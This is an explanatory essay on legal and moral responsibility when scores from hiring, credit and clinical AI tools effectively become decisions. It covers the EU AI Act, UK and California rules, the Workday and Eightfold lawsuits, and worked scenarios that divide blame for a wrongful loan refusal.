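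The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Developers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Experiments on reviewers suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. The students who followed wrong instructions knew that the aid could fail, and the doctors who followed altered advice had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The oversight article does not require developers to show that reviewers catch errors.

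The law is more specific about face identification, requiring at least two trained people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Both people may still make the same mistake if the match is a lookalike.

Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, a decision about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The word "solely" doesn't appear in this provision, so a loan applicant could use the right even if a careful officer made the decision. None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case, but a regulator could reasonably argue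 that an officer with 200 files a day lacks the necessary support.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Suppose an employer scores CVs with a general-purpose chatbot that its developer never offered for hiring. Giving the system this high-risk purpose legally makes the employer its provider. The employer then has to manage risks, test accuracy, write technical documentation and design the human oversight. The original developer normally has to help by providing information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that forbids high-risk uses may therefore protect the developer even if customers ignore it.

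For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine a hiring system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the system is responsible for making it comply with the law, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Without that information, it is also harder for the recruiters to oversee the system.

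In the process they describe, the final decision stays with human resources staff, but they review only the shortlist.

The rule on changed purposes also doesn't cover the most common way advice becomes automatic. Suppose an employer buys a product made for hiring, whose instructions require recruiters to read every application, and later lets software reject everyone who scores below 60. The purpose is still recruitment and the product was already high-risk, so this rule doesn't apply. The employer has probably broken its duty to follow the instructions. The stated purpose includes the conditions of use, so a regulator might also make the untested argument that removing the reviewers is a "substantial modification", which would make the employer a provider under a different rule.

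The EU AI Act's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

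### British and American tests

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision there counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Any assessment of this has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, but the organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them comment, get human intervention and contest it.

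In a case like HMRC's Child Benefit scheme, the result of this test would depend on what the temporary staff did between the airline match and the suspended payment. If they only opened the enquiry and sent the letter, their involvement does not seem meaningful.

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business stays outside them if a person:

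- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

Businesses covered by the rules must give notice, explain the technology on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. Instead of an opt-out, a business can often offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

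An officer who clicks "confirm" without opening the file fails the second requirement. A judge who reads the file meets all three, however much a recommendation influences her. An earlier draft would have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator removed that provision in 2025.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute took the wider view, covering any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that its output helped make the decision and could change the result. Kentucky's bail recommendation would probably have met that test, since it changed thousands of decisions that judges were free to make differently. A test this wide avoids arguments about whether review was real, but it puts the same duties on a company with excellent reviewers as on one with none, so neither has much reason to pay for good review. The legislature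 postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, and took up a replacement in 2026, so the original wording is more useful as an example of a wide test than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must now do.

### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device depends partly on how much health professionals are meant to rely on it. Under a 2016 statute, software that gives them recommendations is not a device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that it doesn't analyse medical images. Another is that the developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

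The FDA read this exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. It treated software as a device if it gave a patient's probability of a specific condition or raised alerts in emergencies, when a doctor has little time to review anything. It cited automation bias as one reason. In January 2026 it relaxed the guidance. Among other changes, it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation because only one option makes clinical sense, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

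This test depends on what the developer intends and builds. A developer can satisfy it by showing the doctor the patient data and medical evidence behind a recommendation. If a hospital then orders nurses to act on every recommendation, as some do with sepsis alerts, that order doesn't by itself change what the developer intended. A nurse may review the basis for a recommendation, conclude that it is wrong, and still have to follow it.

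### Purpose, practice and freedom to disagree

| Rule | When the stricter treatment applies | What this mainly depends on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, for companies that sell scores | Customers draw strongly on the score | Deployer's practice | In force, with changes proposed |
| GDPR Article 22, for organisations with their own reviewers | The reviewer merely accepts the output | Reviewer's real freedom | In force, with changes proposed |
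| EU AI Act | The system has a listed high-risk purpose | Developer's stated purpose | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK data protection law | No meaningful human involvement | Reviewer's real freedom | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | No reviewer who understands the output, analyses the case and can change the result | Reviewer's knowledge, work and authority | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
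| Colorado's 2024 statute | The output helps to make the decision and could alter it | Deployer's practice | Postponed in 2025, replacement taken up in 2026 |
| US rules on clinical software | The professional can't independently review the basis | Developer's stated purpose and design | In force, guidance revised January 2026 |

Under a purpose test, a developer can work out its legal position before it sells anything, and a regulator can check that position from the documents. But the position does not change if a customer dismisses its reviewers. Tests of the deployer's practice take such changes into account, which makes the developer's legal position depend on facts that it may never see.

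The reviewer's freedom to disagree with the score is closest to what people care about when they ask whether a human decided. It is also the hardest to establish, because an employer can easily grant that freedom on paper. A care coordinator like the ones the nH Predict plaintiffs describe can approve extra days on her own, so a regulator who read only her job description would conclude that she was free to disagree with the forecast. The regulator would need her employer's disciplinary records to learn that she might lose her job for doing so.

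## Who is responsible when advice has become the decision?

A refused applicant can use data protection law to establish whether the decision counts as automated, but that law doesn't settle who should answer for the decision if it was wrong.

Suppose a man with two part-time jobs applies for a loan. The scoring model counts the income from only one job and gives him a 23% chance of default, which the lender's rule labels "refuse". With both incomes he would have scored 9%, and the lender would have approved him. His file includes payslips from both jobs. But the loan officer has 200 files to finish in a seven-hour day, about two minutes for each, and she confirms the refusal without looking at the payslips.

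The developer built a score that was badly wrong about this man, and the developer could foresee that lenders would refuse people automatically at a cut-off, as mortgage lenders did at 620. In its defence, it did not choose the 20% cut-off or the officer's workload, and it never saw the payslips. Every score is wrong about some people, and the developer told lenders to look at other evidence, which would have exposed this mistake.

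The lender chose the cut-off and the workload, and it kept the money it saved on staff. Its best defence is that it couldn't inspect the model. The developer keeps its method secret, the published accuracy figures looked good, and nobody told the lender that second incomes might go missing. That may excuse the lender for trusting the score in general, but not for giving its officers two minutes to catch its mistakes.

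The officer could have opened the payslips with one click before she signed the refusal. But if a proper check takes ten minutes, she had time to check only 42 of the 200 files. She could formally overrule the score, but her manager expected her to agree with it 95% of the time.

These defences can all be true at once, so everyone involved may have a good excuse for the man losing his loan. A federal court in California is currently considering the developer's defence in an employment case.

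### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software. All of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf. Mobley argued that employers had handed Workday one of their own tasks, choosing whom to interview.

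Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, let this argument go ahead. She dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose but kept those about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever anyone intended. She wrote that, according to the complaint, the software didn't just apply employers' criteria "in a rote way" but was "participating in the decision-making process". At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin ruled only that the allegation was plausible, not that Workday's software had done any of this. Some of the support came from Workday's website, where the company offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

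Lin also asked Workday about an imaginary supplier whose software screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that it appears nobody would be liable unless the supplier can be held liable as an agent.

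In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim as a "collective". Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also argued that its software can't reject people without the employer taking some part. Lin replied that participating in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically. On that reading, a developer could be an agent even if a recruiter makes every rejection.

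The order was preliminary, and its only direct effect was that people, possibly many, would receive notice of the case. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday as telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software, but the legal scholar Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, describes these as applications that Workday *processed*. Neither description shows how many the AI features had scored.

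### Who has the evidence

The plaintiffs then had to get data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain what magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that Workday had to give them. Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over demographic reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same AI tools to hire.

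In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Lin disagreed. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination, if the plaintiffs can prove any. Lin struck out a separate theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

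Workday denies all the claims against it. After the June ruling, a spokesperson told HR Dive that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups.

*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that the plaintiffs are now asking to represent whole classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Because each customer switches on and configures the features, and recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject,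 Workday argues that a court would have to judge separately for each job whether it acted as an agent. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people in the collective.

The job-by-job argument may be Workday's strongest. In 2025 Lin let the collective go ahead regardless of how much weight particular employers gave the recommendations, because the central question was whether the system put older applicants at a disadvantage, which could have one answer for everyone. But whether an employer handed over a decision depends on what its recruiters did with applications labelled "low". One employer may have ignored the label, while another may never have opened those applications.

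Another of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so the useful comparison is how often each group got them. Suppose 5% of applicants got an interview without the feature and 3% with it. The declarations would look much the same in both groups, even though the feature would have denied interviews to two out of every five applicants who would otherwise have got one.

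The plaintiffs' evidence also has a serious gap. According to Workday, their expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. To show that the system disadvantages older people, the plaintiffs will eventually need to compare outcomes by age.

Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or that Workday is liable.

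### Does taking part matter more than control?

Chang argues that courts should look at whether a developer substantively takes part in a decision, more than at who formally controls it. The law doesn't define "agent", so judges use the traditional legal meaning of someone who acts for another person and is subject to that person's control. A developer could object that it is an independent contractor, because an employer can't see inside the model, let alone direct it. Chang answers that a *right* to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule them in individual cases or cancel the contract.

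Workday's statement that customers keep full control supports the claim that the employers made the decisions. But if Chang is right, it is also evidence of the control that an agency relationship requires, so it helps Workday less than one might expect.

Chang uses "decisional weight" to distinguish an agent from the maker of a mere tool. A database of candidates with no scores has none. In a similar example from Lin, the maker of a spreadsheet is not the agent of an employer who uses it to filter out everyone over 40. Software that rejects people before any recruiter sees them has a great deal of weight. Chang puts a recommendation that recruiters may overrule, but almost never do, in the same class as automatic rejection. Early in a case, plaintiffs could point to signs such as rejections that arrive faster than anyone could read the application, or a score below which nobody gets an interview.

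This seems better than relying on the contract, since any employer can write "the recruiter decides" into one. But a low override rate is ambiguous here too, and a rejection at 1:50 a.m. shows that a computer sent the email, but not whose rule it applied. If the employer had told the software to reject anyone without a driving licence, the software was applying the employer's criteria by rote, which Lin contrasted with participation. Telling these cases apart requires the system's logs.

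The test also makes a developer's legal status depend on its customers' habits, as the SCHUFA judgment did for credit bureaus. On Chang's account, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

Chang expects developers to object that this liability would paralyse their industry, and replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under it for decades. Developers and employers can also agree in their contracts who pays. California has already moved in this direction. Under its employment rules in force since October 2025, anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system, counts as the employer's agent.

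### Kistler v. Eightfold

Another lawsuit avoids the question of who decided. In January 2026 two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold over its match scores from 0 to 5. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they argue that the scores are consumer reports, like the ones credit bureaus sell, so applicants should be able to see them and correct mistakes. They also allege that nobody ever sees many of the low-ranked candidates, but they don't accuse the company of discrimination.

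Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report is information from a reporting agency about matters such as a person's reputation or personal characteristics, which somebody uses or expects to use as "a factor" in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. If the theory that hiring scores are consumer reports succeeds, an applicant won't have to show that the score settled the outcome, or even that the recruiter gave it much weight, because the score only has to be a factor.

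The plaintiffs do have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The complaint alleges that it gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. It also quotes Eightfold's material about analysing "public sources like career sites, job boards, and resume databases". Eightfold told Kulp that it uses only data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide, and that it doesn't "scrape social media and the like". These statements may be compatible, because a company could train a model on a billion public profiles and then score a particular applicant from her CV alone. A court would have to decide whether such a company was assembling or evaluating information about her in the legal sense.

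In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argued that it makes software employers use internally, and that the law doesn't cover such software. By then the case had moved from state to federal court, and at the end of that month Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described it as still in the pleading stage. No court seems to have ruled since on whether the scores are consumer reports.

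If the job seekers win, the law firm ZwillGen expects that developers of hiring scores might need procedures to make the scores as accurate as possible and a way to investigate disputes, while employers might need applicants' authorisation before using the scores. Even if both complied, an employer could still read only the top 40 applications. The employment law professor Pauline Kim told Kulp that the 1970 law would provide "only limited transparency", which would probably not be enough to make these systems fair.

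Chang thinks the lawyers chose this law because Eightfold only recommends candidates, and so has less influence on the decision than Workday. This is a guess about their strategy, but the strategy would make sense, because it is much easier to prove that a score was a factor in a decision than to prove that it was the decision.

### When following the advice injures someone

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive deals more directly with foreseeable misuse. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

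A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which can go beyond the use the maker intended. The directive's introductory text explains that this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as when a machine operator loses concentration. It adds that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. So a developer whose alert is labelled "for information only" could still be liable if it was foreseeable that tired nurses would follow it.

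A sepsis protocol would have given the dialysis patient in Nevada a large dose of fluid. If an EU hospital using a new product gave a similar patient that fluid and it injured him, he might claim against the alert's developer. He could argue that the developer knew hospitals attached treatment to its alerts and should have made the software check for dialysis first.

The developer would have two good replies. The first is that a hospital that makes fluid mandatory has made a deliberate decision, which is perhaps less foreseeable than a lapse in concentration. The second is that one false alarm doesn't show that an alert is defective. An alert can be safe as a trigger for a blood test but not for treatment, so whether it is defective depends on which of those uses the court considers foreseeable. Evidence of how hospitals use the alerts would therefore matter a great deal.

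If the court found a defect, the patient could claim full compensation from the developer despite the hospital's mistake. The developer could then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

These rules do not help the man who lost his loan, because they cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or a missed loan or job. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

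### Can a developer supply only the probability?

Philosophers had a similar argument about scientists in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis always requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

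Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can give the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so a scientist couldn't choose one standard of evidence that suited them all.

Jeffrey's reply is a more careful form of the developer's defence. The developer supplied the 23% risk estimate, and the lender decided that 23% was too high. The same risk might be fine for a £200 loan but far too high for a mortgage, and the developer doesn't know which the applicant wants.

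Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who gives a probability has to accept that the evidence supports that probability, and that she could be wrong about this too. Jeffrey didn't think that having a degree of confidence meant accepting a further hypothesis about it. But Rudner has a point in the loan case, because the developer had to choose how to treat a second income that it couldn't verify. Counting such incomes as zero would make the score too high for honest people with two jobs, while counting them in full would make it too low for people who had invented a job. The developer had to decide which mistake was worse before it could calculate any probability, and the lender who saw "23%" had no way to know that the other choice would have produced 9%.

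Jeffrey's argument also protects only developers who report a probability and nothing more. A developer that rates a candidate "low", or ships its product with a cut-off switched on, has already made some of the judgement that Jeffrey wanted to leave to others. A language model that marks an interview answer 3 out of 4 hasn't supplied a probability.

So in the loan case the argument gives the developer a good answer to complaints about the 20% cut-off, but not to complaints about the missing income. The developer could have stayed closer to Jeffrey's ideal by telling the lender that the score left out an income it couldn't verify.

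### Many hands

Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning blame here the "problem of many hands". Dennis Thompson used the term in 1980 to describe how so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in the 1990s.

At least five people contributed to the loan refusal. An engineer at the developer decided to leave out incomes that the software couldn't verify. A product manager didn't mention this in the instructions. At the lender, a risk manager set the cut-off at 20% and an operations manager set the workload at 200 files. Then the officer clicked "confirm". Each of them did something fairly ordinary, and perhaps none knew about all the others.

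Blame shouldn't be split equally among the five people, because several of them could have prevented the refusal alone. If the product manager had warned lenders about missing incomes, the lender could have sent every such file for a proper check. The operations manager could have allowed ten minutes per file. Neither manager had less of a duty to act because four other people also contributed. Otherwise, an organisation could make everyone less responsible by involving more people.

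Compensation is different, because the shares have to add up to the man's loss. If the law makes him prove each person's exact share, he may recover nothing. When several companies are liable, the EU's product liability rules avoid this by letting the injured person claim the full amount from one of them.

The problem can affect evidence as well as blame. In the Workday case, Workday makes the software but doesn't control the applicant data, and some of the employers who have the data sent the plaintiffs back to Workday.

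### The reviewer who takes the blame

When many people contribute to a failure, there may be nobody to blame, but sometimes all the blame falls on the person nearest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers.

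A later outcome fits her account fairly well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But US crash investigators also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers and guard against their complacency. Both the driver and the company were at fault, because Uber had relied on one person to stay alert for hours when she rarely had to intervene.

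If the man with two jobs complains, the lender may find that the officer never opened his payslips and give her a warning. Some reviewers follow recommendations because they fear blame, but following this one would not have protected her. Even a conscientious officer would have had time to check only 42 of the 200 files, which gives a 21% chance of checking his unless something had drawn her attention to it. Punishing the officer therefore does little to protect the next applicant, because her replacement will have the same two minutes per file.

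Hiring law offers reviewers some protection in the parts of the US where Workday is fighting its case. Individual supervisors there aren't liable under the main federal discrimination laws, according to a 1993 appeal court ruling that Lin discusses. But the ruling doesn't stop an employer from disciplining them.

People can also use Elish's idea to excuse too much. An officer who has plenty of time but doesn't open the file is to blame for that, and calling her a crumple zone would only help her avoid the blame. Whether the label fits depends on how much she could realistically have done.

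### Three versions of the same refusal

These arguments suggest four criteria for dividing responsibility:

- **Control of the threshold:** who set the cut-off, or supplied the default that nobody changed?
- **Knowledge:** who knew that the score was settling cases, or could easily have found out?
- **Ability to prevent:** who could have stopped the mistake at a reasonable cost?
- **Benefit:** who gained from leaving out the check that would have caught it?

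The man, his payslips and the score of 23% stay the same in each of the following versions.

In the first case, the developer sells the score with no cut-off and forbids automatic refusals. The developer asks the lender how long its officers spend on each file, and the lender falsely answers 20 minutes. The lender then sets the cut-off at 20% and gives each officer 200 files a day.

In the second case, the product comes with "refuse above 20%" switched on, and the developer advertises that lenders can cut their reviewing staff by 80%. The developer's records show that officers confirm 99.5% of refusals, even those barely above the cut-off. The lender is a small company that has never changed the settings, and its officers also get 200 files a day.

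In the third case, the lender uses the cut-off only to choose which files need a closer look. Officers get 20 files a day, which leaves 21 minutes for each, and nobody minds if they disagree with the score. This officer confirms the refusal without opening the payslips because she wants to go home early.

| Criterion | Lender hides its practice | Developer supplies the cut-off | Officer skips a proper review |
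|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the threshold | Lender | Developer, and the lender that left it on | Lender, but only as a cut-off for checking |
| Knowledge | Lender | Both | Officer, about this file |
| Ability to prevent | Lender, or developer by flagging missing income | Both | Officer, or developer by flagging missing income |
| Benefit | Mainly the lender | Both | Officer, slightly |
| Who should mainly answer | Lender | Developer and lender | Officer to her employer, lender to the applicant |

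In the first version, the developer made about as much effort as anyone could expect to find out how the lender used its score, so it should not be held responsible for the automatic refusals. It should still be held responsible for leaving out the second income without telling anyone.

The developer bears much more responsibility in the second version, because it chose the cut-off, sold the product as a way to remove reviewers, and had evidence that the remaining reviewers changed almost nothing. The lender is still partly responsible. It had no way to know how the model treated second incomes, but it could tell without seeing inside the model that two minutes isn't long enough to read a loan file.

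The developer in the second version might look less responsible if it had kept no records, so a company should count as knowing whatever it could easily have learned. Ignorance should be a weak excuse for a developer that never asks a customer for the four totals the jump test needs. It is harder to settle how much a company must do to find out, but it seems fair to expect more when a mistake could injure someone than when it would block a card payment.

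In the third version, the lender ran a good process and one employee ignored it, so she is to blame and the lender has reason to discipline her. But the lender should still compensate the applicant, who dealt with the lender and had no say in which officer got his file.

Benefit counts least of the four, because a shareholder may profit from every refusal without knowing that the score exists. But a company that saved money by removing a check is poorly placed to argue that the check would have cost too much.

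Workday says its customers switch features on, configure them and make the decisions, which would put employers in charge of any cut-off, as in the first version. The plaintiffs' account is closer to the second version, since they rely on Workday's promise to move candidates forward or "disposition" them automatically. Most of the records that could show which account is right for a given job belong to the employers, whom Mobley didn't sue.
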